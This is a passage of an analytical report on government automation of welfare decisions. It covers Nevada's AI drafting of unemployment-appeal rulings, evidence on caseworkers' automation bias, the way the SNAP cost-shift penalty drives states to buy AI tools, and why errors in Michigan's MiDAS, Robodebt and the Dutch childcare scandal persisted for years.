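*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Nevada's situation. In it, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for benefits, each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the food aid programme. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question, and the experiment varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

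Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and an average of 70% with chatbot suggestions. The least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the average to 57%. The most accurate, which were right 96% to 100% of the time, raised it to 76%.

But wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The researchers compared results on 35 questions where some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion.

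| Difficulty | Correct answers without a suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Good advice helped caseworkers most on the hard questions. They usually knew the answers to the easy questions, but bad advice hurt them most there. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the drop from 75% to 30% is imprecise, but it is large enough to be worrying because review relies on people to notice these mistakes.

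The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed with a chatbot did not change significantly with its quality. They also ignored good advice. With chatbots that were right 80% to 93% of the time, a range that includes Nevada's 90%, caseworkers averaged 73% accuracy, lower than if they had copied every answer.

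Suggestions didn't save time either. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. But the questions were multiple-choice and required no drafting, so we can infer little from these times about how long a referee needs to write a ruling.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, and reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This appears to be the same experiment, in which accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, a relative improvement of about 43%. Caseworkers used the chatbot less as the pilot went on, which suggests that people don't inevitably grow dependent on such a tool. But these caseworkers were free to stop using it, and a referee whose agency gives them a draft has less choice.

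The real chatbot that inspired the experiment, made by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy was 76% on a sample of 89 questions rewritten to require open-ended answers. Rulings are also open-ended, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate how accurately a tool would write them.

### Would referees do better?

Referees may be harder to mislead than these caseworkers, who said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three others with similar participants found only weak bias.

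Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an AI system sometimes gave military cadets and members of the public wrong advice on easy tasks. The estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both figures are far lower than the Los Angeles results would suggest, but the task was different, and even 8.3% would matter across thousands of appeals.

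The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias also seems to vary with the interface and with how accountable people are for the outcome, so neither result is enough to predict how DETR's referees will behave. Referees sign their rulings, which gives them a reason to be careful. But approving a draft takes less effort than rewriting it, and disagreeing with the tool leads to an investigation. These investigations could help DETR find faults in the tool, or they could discourage referees from disagreeing with it.

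In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll similarly argues that a referee who often rejects drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed. He adds that the director has publicly championed the tool. State senator Skip Daly expects the change to be gradual: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

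This is a prediction, not a finding about Nevada's referees. Evidence from Michigan gives it some support. The agency there later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled, compared with 85% of those the computer made alone. If DETR's tool only just meets the 90% standard, careful referees should be changing the outcome of about one draft in ten. If they change far fewer, either the tool has become more accurate or the referees are missing errors.

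### Faster appeals, consent and notice

DETR has good reason to speed up appeals, because claimants who eventually win go without income while they wait, and the agency cannot quickly hire more referees when appeals surge. DETR also says the tool applies the law more consistently, though its award entry gives no figures for this. It says the tool helps train new referees and leaves experienced ones more time to judge witnesses' credibility. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the U.S. Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the tool could be worthwhile if referees had enough time to review cases, but that agencies should use such tools only if they are at least as good as a person.

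David Colborne, an IT manager and columnist, doubts that speed will do much good while unemployment rules remain so complicated. In The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI*, he recalls that New Jersey's labor commissioner once brought lawmakers a box containing 7,119 pages of federal unemployment rules. Nevada adds more than 100 pages. Using AI to draft rulings faster would not change these rules, but even under bad rules, claimants who win are better off winning sooner.

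The sharpest objections concern consent and notice. DETR does not need claimants' consent to use the tool, and claimants cannot opt out. Driscoll writes that it is also unclear whether DETR will tell them it is using AI. State senator Dina Neal objects that the agency is "contracting a Nevada citizen's rights without their consent, without their knowledge". A claimant who knew that AI had drafted the ruling could check it for facts nobody had mentioned at the hearing or evidence it left out.

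Driscoll also makes a constitutional argument based on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, in which the US Supreme Court judged the fairness of a benefits procedure by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and the government's interest in efficiency. He argues that unemployed people have a lot to lose and that the tool raises the risk of error. A court might answer that the referee still decides and that the draft is no different from an assistant's memo. Driscoll's argument is much stronger if referees approve drafts without properly checking them.

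People who have examined the system disagree less about privacy. The contract bars Google from using the confidential data for other purposes, and DETR says the company will not have access to personally identifiable information. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and considered the platform secure. He was more worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much and that the model would invent information.

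DETR planned to have a committee check the tool for invented facts and bias weekly during development and quarterly after launch. But in August 2026, five months after the rollout began, Neal said there had been no review of cases in which the state's AI systems had failed or automation bias might have occurred, as Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported. Her colleague Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a person during the appeals process. It is unclear whether the drafting tool played any part in this, since appellants are supposed to have a hearing before a referee.

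A legislative committee agreed that month to propose a bill requiring transparency about government AI and protection against bias in automated decisions. The legislature will consider it in the session that begins in February 2027. Neal expects agencies to say that everything is fine and wants an audit to check whether that is true.

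## Why governments under budget pressure automate eligibility

Michigan's unemployment fund was in debt when the state commissioned MiDAS, and Australian ministers approved Robodebt for its projected savings. Critics often argue from such cases that governments automate welfare mainly to spend less on it. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, made an early and influential version of this argument in a 2019 report to the General Assembly. He argued that governments presented digital welfare as modern and efficient but often introduced it alongside deep budget cuts, narrower eligibility and harsher conditions.

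Alston drew on examples from many countries but did not measure whether governments short of money were more likely to automate. Studying only the famous scandals cannot show this either, because it leaves out governments that faced the same pressure and kept their caseworkers. A recent change to SNAP, the American food aid programme, comes closer to a test because it could leave some states with much larger bills than others.

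### Deficits, fraud and backlogs

Money mattered in most of the cases, but to very different degrees.

| Case | Financial motive | Other motives | How much money explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | Fund in debt | Critical audit, ageing computer system | Much of it |
| Robodebt | Savings promised in the budget | Toughness on welfare | Most of it |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Extra checks had to pay for themselves | Anger over organised fraud | Part of it |
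| Australia's jobseeker penalties | No clear savings target | Enforcing claimants' duties | Little |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Projected savings of €2.4 million a year | Fewer and fairer investigations | Part of it |
| Nevada's appeals tool | Cheaper drafting | Backlog, shortage of referees | Little |
| Togo's Novissi | Too little money for everyone | Speed, no register of incomes | The rationing, but not the use of phone data |

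Australia adopted Robodebt to meet a political target for savings, not because of a fiscal emergency. Such a target can push a government to automate in much the same way as an empty fund.

The Dutch crackdown on fraud began with suspicion of claimants, and a yearly target for recovering money then helped sustain it. Amsterdam also expected savings, but gave them up when it could not rule out discrimination.

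The pandemic is the clearest counterexample. In April 2020 Michigan switched off most of its automated fraud filters to pay people faster. Federal officials were telling states to prioritise speed. Federal money also covered the temporary programmes, and a state has much less reason to build strict checks when another government pays for its mistakes.

### Savings first, evidence later

A government can count a projected saving as soon as it approves a scheme. An Australian cabinet committee approved Robodebt two months before Human Services began testing it. Cancelling the scheme after that would have created a budget shortfall.

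An agency pays for wrongful denials later, if at all. If it wrongly refuses 1,000 people a benefit of $300 a month, it withholds $3.6 million over a year. If 100 of them appeal, win after a year and receive full back pay, the agency returns $360,000 and keeps the rest. Lawsuits can add to the cost, but often a later government pays it. Michigan agreed to its class action settlement seven years after it stopped issuing automatic fraud findings.

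Agencies may also cut staff before they know whether the software works, as Michigan did with MiDAS. An agency that has lost its experienced staff cannot quickly return to manual decisions. New SNAP eligibility workers often need a year or more to become fully proficient, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the recent cuts.

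Vendors have their own reasons to encourage governments to automate quickly. The American software company SAS sells a product that looks for SNAP payment errors. John Maynard, who works there, spent three months visiting dozens of states to discuss their "looming budget crisis" and the product. Maynard said what had been a "nice-to-have" was now a "must-have". Even a vendor on a fixed fee can best win its next contract by pointing to the money its software found. Wrongful refusals that the software prevented are harder to count and do less for the buyer's budget.

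Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants in Michigan's class action, told States Newsroom that private companies were in effect writing regulations, and that the goal was to "save us as much money as possible". The history of MiDAS only partly supports her claim, because the agency adopted its consultants' harsher suggestions but left out the human review they wanted.

### The new bill for American food aid

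Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits and shared the cost of administration with the states. The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, changes both. From 1 October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, sets out how the states' share rises in steps with the error rate. For a state that pays out $2 billion a year in benefits, each step adds $100 million to the annual cost.

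| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost if benefits total $2 billion | States in this band, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $100 million | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $200 million | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million | 19 |

If this state's error rate rises from 7.99% to 8%, its errors increase by only $200,000, but it owes an extra $100 million.

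The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments. In an example from FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, a state issues $10 million in benefits in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, whereas subtracting the underpayments would give 4%. The national rate of 10.62% in fiscal 2025 consisted of 9.28% in overpayments and 1.33% in underpayments, which do not sum exactly because of rounding.

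States had little time to lower their error rates. For the 2028 bill, a state can choose its rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026. Each later bill depends on the rate three years earlier. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so states can no longer change the payments that determine their 2028 and 2029 bills.

An exemption delays the first bill for some of the states with the highest error rates. A rate of at least 13.33% in fiscal 2025 delays it by a year, and a rate that high in 2026 delays it by two. Congress reportedly included the exemption to win over the senators from Alaska, where the rate was 23%. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year and now faces a bill of about $100 million, while Georgia's bill is delayed because its rate was 15.21%.

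Chance also affects what states owe, because auditors estimate each state's error rate from a sample of households. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that this alone will make states' bills swing considerably from year to year. For example, a state whose true rate is 5.8%, estimated with a standard error of half a percentage point, has roughly a one in three chance of being measured at 6% or more and having to pay.

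The law also makes it harder for states to pay for careful manual checks. The federal government's share of SNAP's administrative costs fell from 50% to 25% in October 2026, the start of fiscal 2027, leaving states to pay the other 75% (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2026).

Congress may still delay the benefit bills. On 6 December 2026, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill that would postpone them until fiscal 2030 (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). Republicans had earlier offered a one-year delay. Neither chamber had passed the new deal by then.

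### When a refusal lowers the error rate

*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter from the ACLU of Michigan to the state health department, concludes that the law encourages states to err on the side of denying benefits, because wrongful denials do not count in the error rate.

The incentive is narrower than that, as Corinth shows. The payment error rate, *R*, is the sum of the errors divided by the benefits paid. An error of $58 or less a month does not count if the household is eligible. Suppose a new household would receive a benefit *B*, and the state expects a countable error of *e*. Enrolling the household lowers the state's rate if

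*e* / *B* < *R*.

In a hypothetical state with a 10% error rate, two eligible applicants are each due $300 a month. The first has a steady salary, and the state expects an average error of $9, or 3% of the benefit. Enrolling this applicant lowers the state's error rate, so refusing them would be a mistake even on purely financial grounds. The second works irregular shifts, and the state expects an average error of $60, or 20%. Refusing this applicant keeps the rate lower, although they are just as entitled to the benefit.

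The formula therefore encourages states to refuse eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify. Many of these people have the kind of fluctuating income that produced false debts in Australia. A state could avoid the problem by collecting better information, but that takes money and staff.

Once a state starts paying a share of benefits, it has a second incentive, which is to enrol fewer people. At a 10% share, each of the two applicants costs the state $30 a month, whether or not the payment is accurate. Corinth doubts that this will affect enrolment much, because the federal government will still pay at least 85%. But states must balance their budgets, and Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that a state that can afford only half its bill has few lawful ways to cut it. Federal rules largely determine who qualifies and how much they receive, so paperwork is the main way states can reduce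 the number of people they pay.

The federal government measures faulty refusals, but states face no comparable penalty for them. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that in fiscal 2023, states made some error in 44.5% of the cases in which they denied, ended or suspended benefits. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and many of the other errors involved unclear notices or missed deadlines, so the total does not mean that 44.5% of these people were eligible. Michigan's rate on the same measure was 49.83% in fiscal 2024, according to the state results table in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

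Before fiscal 2003, states with payment error rates below 6% could receive extra federal money for administration, but only if their rate of invalid denials was also below a national limit (federal statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *7 USC 2025*), so a state could not earn the money by wrongly refusing large numbers of people.

### What the states have bought

Several states have responded to the new law by buying AI. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes tools in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia and a planned one in Florida. The table shows these tools alongside Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates of what each state would owe for fiscal 2028 at its 2025 error rate.

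| State | Error rate, fiscal 2025 | Estimated yearly bill | Tool | Reported result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Michigan | 9.89% | $300 million | MiCARA, an AI case reader | $150,000 of potential errors in three months |
| Nevada | 6.22% | $50 million | SAS, about $1 million | $130,000 of monthly overpayments |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | $30 million | SAS, nearly $900,000 | Fully operational in early 2027 |
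| Florida | 12.97% | $900 million | Machine learning, $4 million approved | None yet |

The tools cost little compared with the bills. Nevada's estimated bill implies that it pays out about $1 billion in benefits a year, so it could get its error rate below 6% by eliminating a little over $2.2 million in errors. Preventing the overpayments that SAS reports for a full year would eliminate about $1.6 million, roughly 70% of what it needs. Because a small improvement could save the state $50 million, the purchase is easy to justify even if the software finds few errors.

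Nevada is also good evidence that the threshold itself drives adoption. SAS acknowledges that the state's error rate had historically been well below the national average. In fiscal 2024 it was 5.94%, just under the limit. Without the new penalty, Nevada would have had much less reason to spend $1 million to reduce it further.

Michigan has much further to go. MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules, reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified potential errors worth about $9 per case. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, called this "a massive improvement". But Michigan would have to cut errors by about $57 million a year to get below 8%. Even if every error MiCARA found would have recurred for 12 months, a year of reviews at that pace would prevent only about $7 million in errors. Knezek wants to scan every case, which could prevent considerably more.

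The published results do not show how many correct cases these tools flagged. Michigan has not disclosed MiCARA's rate of wrong flags. Nevada says its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but it has not published error rates to support this. Officials in both states say caseworkers make the final decisions. The tools could still affect claimants if staff respond to a flag by demanding another document that an eligible person cannot easily get.

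It is also unclear whether Michigan obtained federal approval. USDA requires states to seek approval and explain how the technology will affect access to benefits before they use machine learning to assess SNAP cases. In July 2026 the ACLU asked the state for the documents this process requires and for any internal discussion of the 6% threshold.

Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* reports that legislative leaders added the $4 million for the vendor to the state budget just before they finalised it. Seven of Florida's members of Congress accepted that the state had to act urgently but objected to what they called a "relatively unproven technology". West Virginia's system will arrive too late to affect the state's first two bills under current law, because those depend on payments made before October 2026.

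States are automating other benefits under the same law. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Both Medicaid and SNAP are due to require more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, so agencies will have more work even if the number of claimants does not rise. This gives them a staffing reason to automate, though it results from the same budget law.

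### Has the penalty pushed people off food aid?

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona, while unemployment rose slightly nationwide. Arizona had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before it tightened its paperwork rules, and was aiming for an error rate below 6%. Some applicants said they had to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived with them. Others could not get through by phone for a required interview. Arizona has since relaxed the rule on proving who lives in a household.

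A smaller programme will also cost Arizona less. A 15% share of the $2.0 billion spent in fiscal 2025 would have been $293 million. Bergh and Rosenbaum, using payments from early fiscal 2026, estimate the state's bill at about $200 million.

Corinth tested nationwide whether caseloads had fallen more in states with more to gain from a lower error rate. States with fiscal 2024 error rates between 6% and 13.33% had the strongest incentive, because a lower rate in 2026 could reduce their bills for two years. Their caseloads fell by an average of 10.3%, or 9.0% without Arizona. States above 13.33% had a reason to keep their rates high, and their caseloads fell by 7.2%. For states below 6%, Corinth reports a fall of 7.0% in the text, but the state figures in the appendix average 8.7%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

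This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that financial pressure causes exclusion, but the test was early. It could not detect a response common to all states, and states may have prepared for later years, when the special rules no longer apply. It also grouped Nevada with the weak-incentive states, although Nevada was 0.06 percentage points from the threshold and its caseload fell by 18.6%. Corinth found similar results using 2025 error rates, which move Nevada into the group with the strongest incentive.

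Other parts of the law, such as wider work requirements and tighter rules for immigrants, took effect over the same period, so the national fall cannot show how many people lost food aid because of the penalty. Corinth measured caseloads, not software purchases, and did not test whether states under more pressure were more likely to buy AI.

### The case for better checking

AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (2026) defends the penalty on states with high error rates partly on the grounds that correct payments keep families out of debt. Federal rules require states to try to recover overpayments, often from future benefits, even when the household did nothing wrong. Before the 2025 law, states faced little or no penalty for high error rates, so they had less reason to prevent these debts.

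Most payment errors are honest mistakes, and state agencies caused more than half of the overpayments by value in fiscal 2023. This supports using software to catch mistakes before payment, but makes a flag weaker evidence of fraud. The same software could help people the state underpays. Underpayments come to about $1.3 billion a year, or 1.33% of $95.8 billion in benefits.

The SNAP error rate formula gives states a reason to look for underpayments. If a household is due $300 and receives $400, its payment has an error rate of 100/400, or 25%. If it receives $200, the rate is 100/200, or 50%. A $100 underpayment therefore raises a state's rate more than a $100 overpayment. But AEI's *How Fixing SNAP's Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* reports that overpayments exceeded underpayments in every state in fiscal 2025, so a state looking for the largest errors will still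 mostly find cases where the correction takes money away from the household.

Some uses of automation are unlikely to lead to false accusations. Code for America, a non-profit that helps states with technology, suggests using AI to spot blurry documents, read payslips and combine duplicate applications, according to StateScoop's *States are trying to reduce SNAP error rates*. A caseworker who is told immediately that a photograph is unreadable can ask for another before refusing the claim.

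Overwork also causes mistakes. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026), based on research in eight states, describes one worker who was assigned more than 2,000 tasks and reports that staff commonly use over a dozen systems and manuals for a single case. It recommends reducing this burden to improve accuracy. The National Governors Association's *SNAP Payment Accuracy* advises states to automate income calculations but warns against responding to errors with stricter verification, which can cause delays and new mistakes.

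Many lawmakers have nevertheless favoured stricter verification. They introduced roughly 100 bills in 35 states in 2026 in response to the federal law, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches*. Bills in nine states would require all citizens who apply for SNAP to document their citizenship or have the Department of Homeland Security verify it. Several have become law, including in Tennessee, Indiana and Utah.

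## Why the errors stayed hidden for years

Budget pressure helps explain why agencies adopted faulty systems, but not why they kept using them. Michigan's automatic fraud findings lasted almost two years, Robodebt more than four, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule about ten. In all three cases, someone in a position to know had raised a problem long before the practice ended.

### How long each fault lasted

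The table gives an early warning on record for each fault, though others may have come before it.

| Fault | Duration | Early warning | From warning to stop | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | October 2013 to August 2015 (22 months) | A judge blamed the software, April 2014 | 16 months | The agency's director, after staff warnings |
| Robodebt's income averaging | July 2015 to November 2019 (52 months) | In-house lawyers, late 2014 | The whole scheme | Federal Court cases |
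| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | 2009 to October 2019 (about 10 years) | National Ombudsman, August 2017 | 26 months | The highest administrative court |
| Nationality in the Dutch risk score | 2013 to October 2018 (about 5 years) | Not known | Not known | Routine retraining of the model |
| Australian jobseeker cancellations for repeated failures | April 2022 to July 2024 (27 months) | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | 10 months | The department, after legal advice |
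| Two days too few for jobseekers to reconnect | December 2020 to September 2024 (45 months) | The department's own staff, September 2024 | Under a month | The department |

The Dutch figure could be higher. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the excessive repayment demands from 2004, although the tax office did not settle on full cancellation until 2009. The nationality indicator disappeared almost by accident, two years before the data protection authority found it discriminatory.

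Publicity alone did not stop any of these faults. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of the Australian parliament, recalls warning the public, ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016. The press was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of that year, but income averaging continued for almost three more years.

Journalists and politicians had more influence over the correction of past mistakes. In May 2016 Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called the state's system "lawless" and warned that it could lose federal money, Michigan Public reported. The agency later thanked Levin for drawing attention to the problems. But 17 months passed between the end of the automatic findings and January 2017, when a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting on any that staff had not individually reviewed and confirmed, according to the Associated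 Press (2017).

The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, found serious failings in all branches of government in the Dutch case but concluded that the rule of law "eventually" worked (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021). That is true of the institutions, but for many families the correction came years after the tax office had collected the money.

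### From one wrong decision to a corrected system

To expose a fault, a wronged claimant must receive the notice, realise that it may be wrong, contest it and win. The agency must then apply the result to everyone else. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 people, with these illustrative chances of getting through each step.

| Step | Share who get through | Claimants left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Receives the notice | 80% | 800 |
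| Understands that it may be wrong | 60% | 480 |
| Contests it | 30% | 144 |
| Wins | 70% | 101 |
| The win changes the system | 1% | 1 |

None of the first four chances is especially low, but together they leave only about 10% of the wronged claimants with a win. If *n* people win, and each win has an independent chance *s* of changing the system, then

chance that the system changes = 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

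With 101 wins and a 1% chance each, this probability is 64%. With 10 wins, it is below 10%. If *s* rose to 5%, for example because the agency published the rulings, the probability with 101 wins would be over 99%.

In Michigan, only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7%, got through the first three steps. The agency later reversed about 44,000 findings that claimants had never appealed. Even if every appealed finding that judges did not uphold was wrong, only about 4,600 faulty findings, roughly one in ten, came before a judge.

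Yet those few appeals could have revealed the problem if anyone had used them to estimate the error rate. Judges declined to uphold 92% of the appealed findings, and the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that were not appealed. The appeals therefore overstated the error rate, but they showed roughly how large the problem was, and several thousand cases were more than enough to detect it.

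### Notices that do not explain the accusation

On 9 May 2014, Michigan's agency issued six notices to Lillian Scott under four case numbers. In one, the agency accused her of intentionally misleading it but gave no grounds. In another, under a different case number, it did not mention deception but found that she had quit her job. She did not appeal in time, and the agency took her tax refunds and garnished her wages.

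When Scott protested in 2018, the agency told her she was too late. She testified that she had never received the notices, but an administrative judge did not believe her, and an appeals commission and a county court upheld that ruling. In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that nobody could reasonably have worked out the accusation from this bundle of notices. It had already voided two of the findings because the agency had skipped a required first decision. On the remaining fraud finding, which the agency had made nine years earlier, Scott won only 30 days to file an appeal. The opinion is unpublished, so other Michigan courts don't have to follow it.

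The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced clearer instructions for appeals in *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025), a decade after it had stopped the automatic findings.

Even a clear notice may not reveal the fault. In Australia, the computer cancelled people's payments after their third failure in the penalty zone. They could see the penalty, but they could not see that the official had skipped one of the two questions the law required. Those who really had missed the appointment had little reason to suspect that the cancellation was unlawful.

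### Why so few people appeal

Law professor Terry Carney ruled against averaging in March 2017, when he was a tribunal member. Carney (2026) calculates in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. The department had not labelled these cases, so officials had to search the tribunal files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. The table compares Robodebt with Michigan and with California's pandemic disqualifications.

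| Decisions | Number | Appealed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | 67,739 | 4,955 | 7% |
| California claims disqualified for not responding | 3.4 million | about 200,000 | 6% |
| Robodebt debts | 794,000 | about 400 | 0.05% |

The Australian figure is not fully comparable because it leaves out an unknown number of people who complained to the department and went no further. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and such a low rate of challenge would have made other faults nearly invisible. If Australians had challenged the 985 unlawful jobseeker cancellations at the same rate, the expected number of tribunal cases would have been less than one. Carney notes that the tribunal never identified those cancellations as a problem.

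Robodebt's debts averaged about A$2,200, several weeks of benefit for most claimants, so small debts do not explain the low rate. Some people may have thought they owed the money because the annual income on the letter was often correct.

Carney partly blames administrative burden, researchers' term for the effort of learning how a programme works and complying with its demands, and the stress or shame that comes with it. In a review that Carney cites, Aske Halling and Martin Baekgaard conclude that these burdens are likely to weigh most on people with the least money, knowledge and confidence in dealing with officials.

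Robodebt claimants generally had to go through two internal reviews before they could apply to the tribunal, although the law required only the second. The department could also avoid issuing the formal final decision that claimants needed in order to appeal, which left them arguing with the same officials. Carney acknowledges that Australian studies have shown how burdens affect access to benefits, but not yet access to appeals. He reports more direct evidence from Britain, where compulsory internal reviews have reduced the number of people who reach a tribunal.

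Shame and fear probably also reduced the number of people who challenged their debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Holmes recommended that the benefits agency avoid language that adds to the stigma of receiving support, and urged politicians to stop setting taxpayers against welfare recipients. The testimony behind these recommendations shows that many people felt like criminals, but not how many paid for that reason.

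Lawyers were decisive in Australia. Both claimants whose court cases ended income averaging had legal help, which most people who go to the tribunal lack. Carney warns that no law stops a future government from again barring legal aid commissions from bringing public interest cases. He contrasts Robodebt with a 1977 dispute over unemployment payments for school leavers, which the High Court ruled on within months, even though most of Australia's modern system for challenging officials did not yet exist.

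The same obstacles limit what researchers can learn from court records. Gules-Guctas, of Ohio State University, analysed 71 American court cases about benefit decisions made with algorithms and traced the errors to flawed data, poor design and the limits of the systems. The study helps explain what goes wrong, but it leaves out people who never got to court, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how common such errors are.

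Claimants may have to return another form even when the state agrees to pay. To qualify for money from Michigan's class action settlement, they had to return a signed release by 19 August 2024, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024). People who missed the original accusation because they had moved or stopped opening official letters could miss out on the settlement for the same reason.

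### Wins that changed nothing

Some Michigan claimants could not get a hearing even after they appealed. Government Technology reported that in May 2015 a supervisor took an appeal away from a judge and returned it to the agency because the new computer system could not reproduce a decision from the old one. Others won only in part. Blanche Jackson won her appeal of a fraud finding, but the state still said she owed $4,000.

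In the Dutch case, the process for correcting errors failed at the hearing. As long as the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, more appeals would only have led to more defeats.

Australians who challenged their Robodebt debts at the tribunal often won. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal, Kyrou (2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Carney counts around 210 rulings against Robodebt, and the minister Bill Shorten counted 156. Kyrou's total is larger than the roughly 400 Robodebt cases that Carney's rate implies, so their definitions must differ. On any of these counts, the department lost repeatedly and never appealed.

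The hearings were private, and the department normally did not attend. Before ruling in March 2017, Carney invited the department to take part and asked it to answer specific legal questions. It did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered. Its lawyers then found no grounds for challenging the ruling, but the department continued averaging, partly because some other tribunal members had allowed the practice.

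An appeal would have moved the dispute to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were usually published. In May 2018 an official advised against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department also avoided a public ruling when it conceded a case early, as it did by reducing Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero. Kyrou believes the tribunal's new powers would have forced the issue to be addressed by March 2017, but he accepts that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle.

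The same department handled all 210 of Carney's rulings and could treat each as a decision about a single debt, so their chances of ending income averaging were not independent. If each had had an independent 2% chance, the probability of all 210 failing would have been about 1 in 70. One ruling did help prompt the outside legal advice of 2018, but officials left that advice in draft.

Some managers did not read the rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the head of the department's appeals branch, Ms Bundy, had not read Carney's. She told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Not everyone in the branch would have been qualified to assess them, but the workload does not explain why its manager missed one that challenged the department's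 largest debt programme.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four agencies used tribunal outcomes. Even after Robodebt, Services Australia, which now administers benefits, had no agency-wide strategy for learning from them. The agencies learned especially little from cases they settled. An agency that settles its weakest cases and studies only the rulings will underestimate its own mistakes. Some agencies also left tribunal work to fairly junior lawyers.

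### What agencies counted

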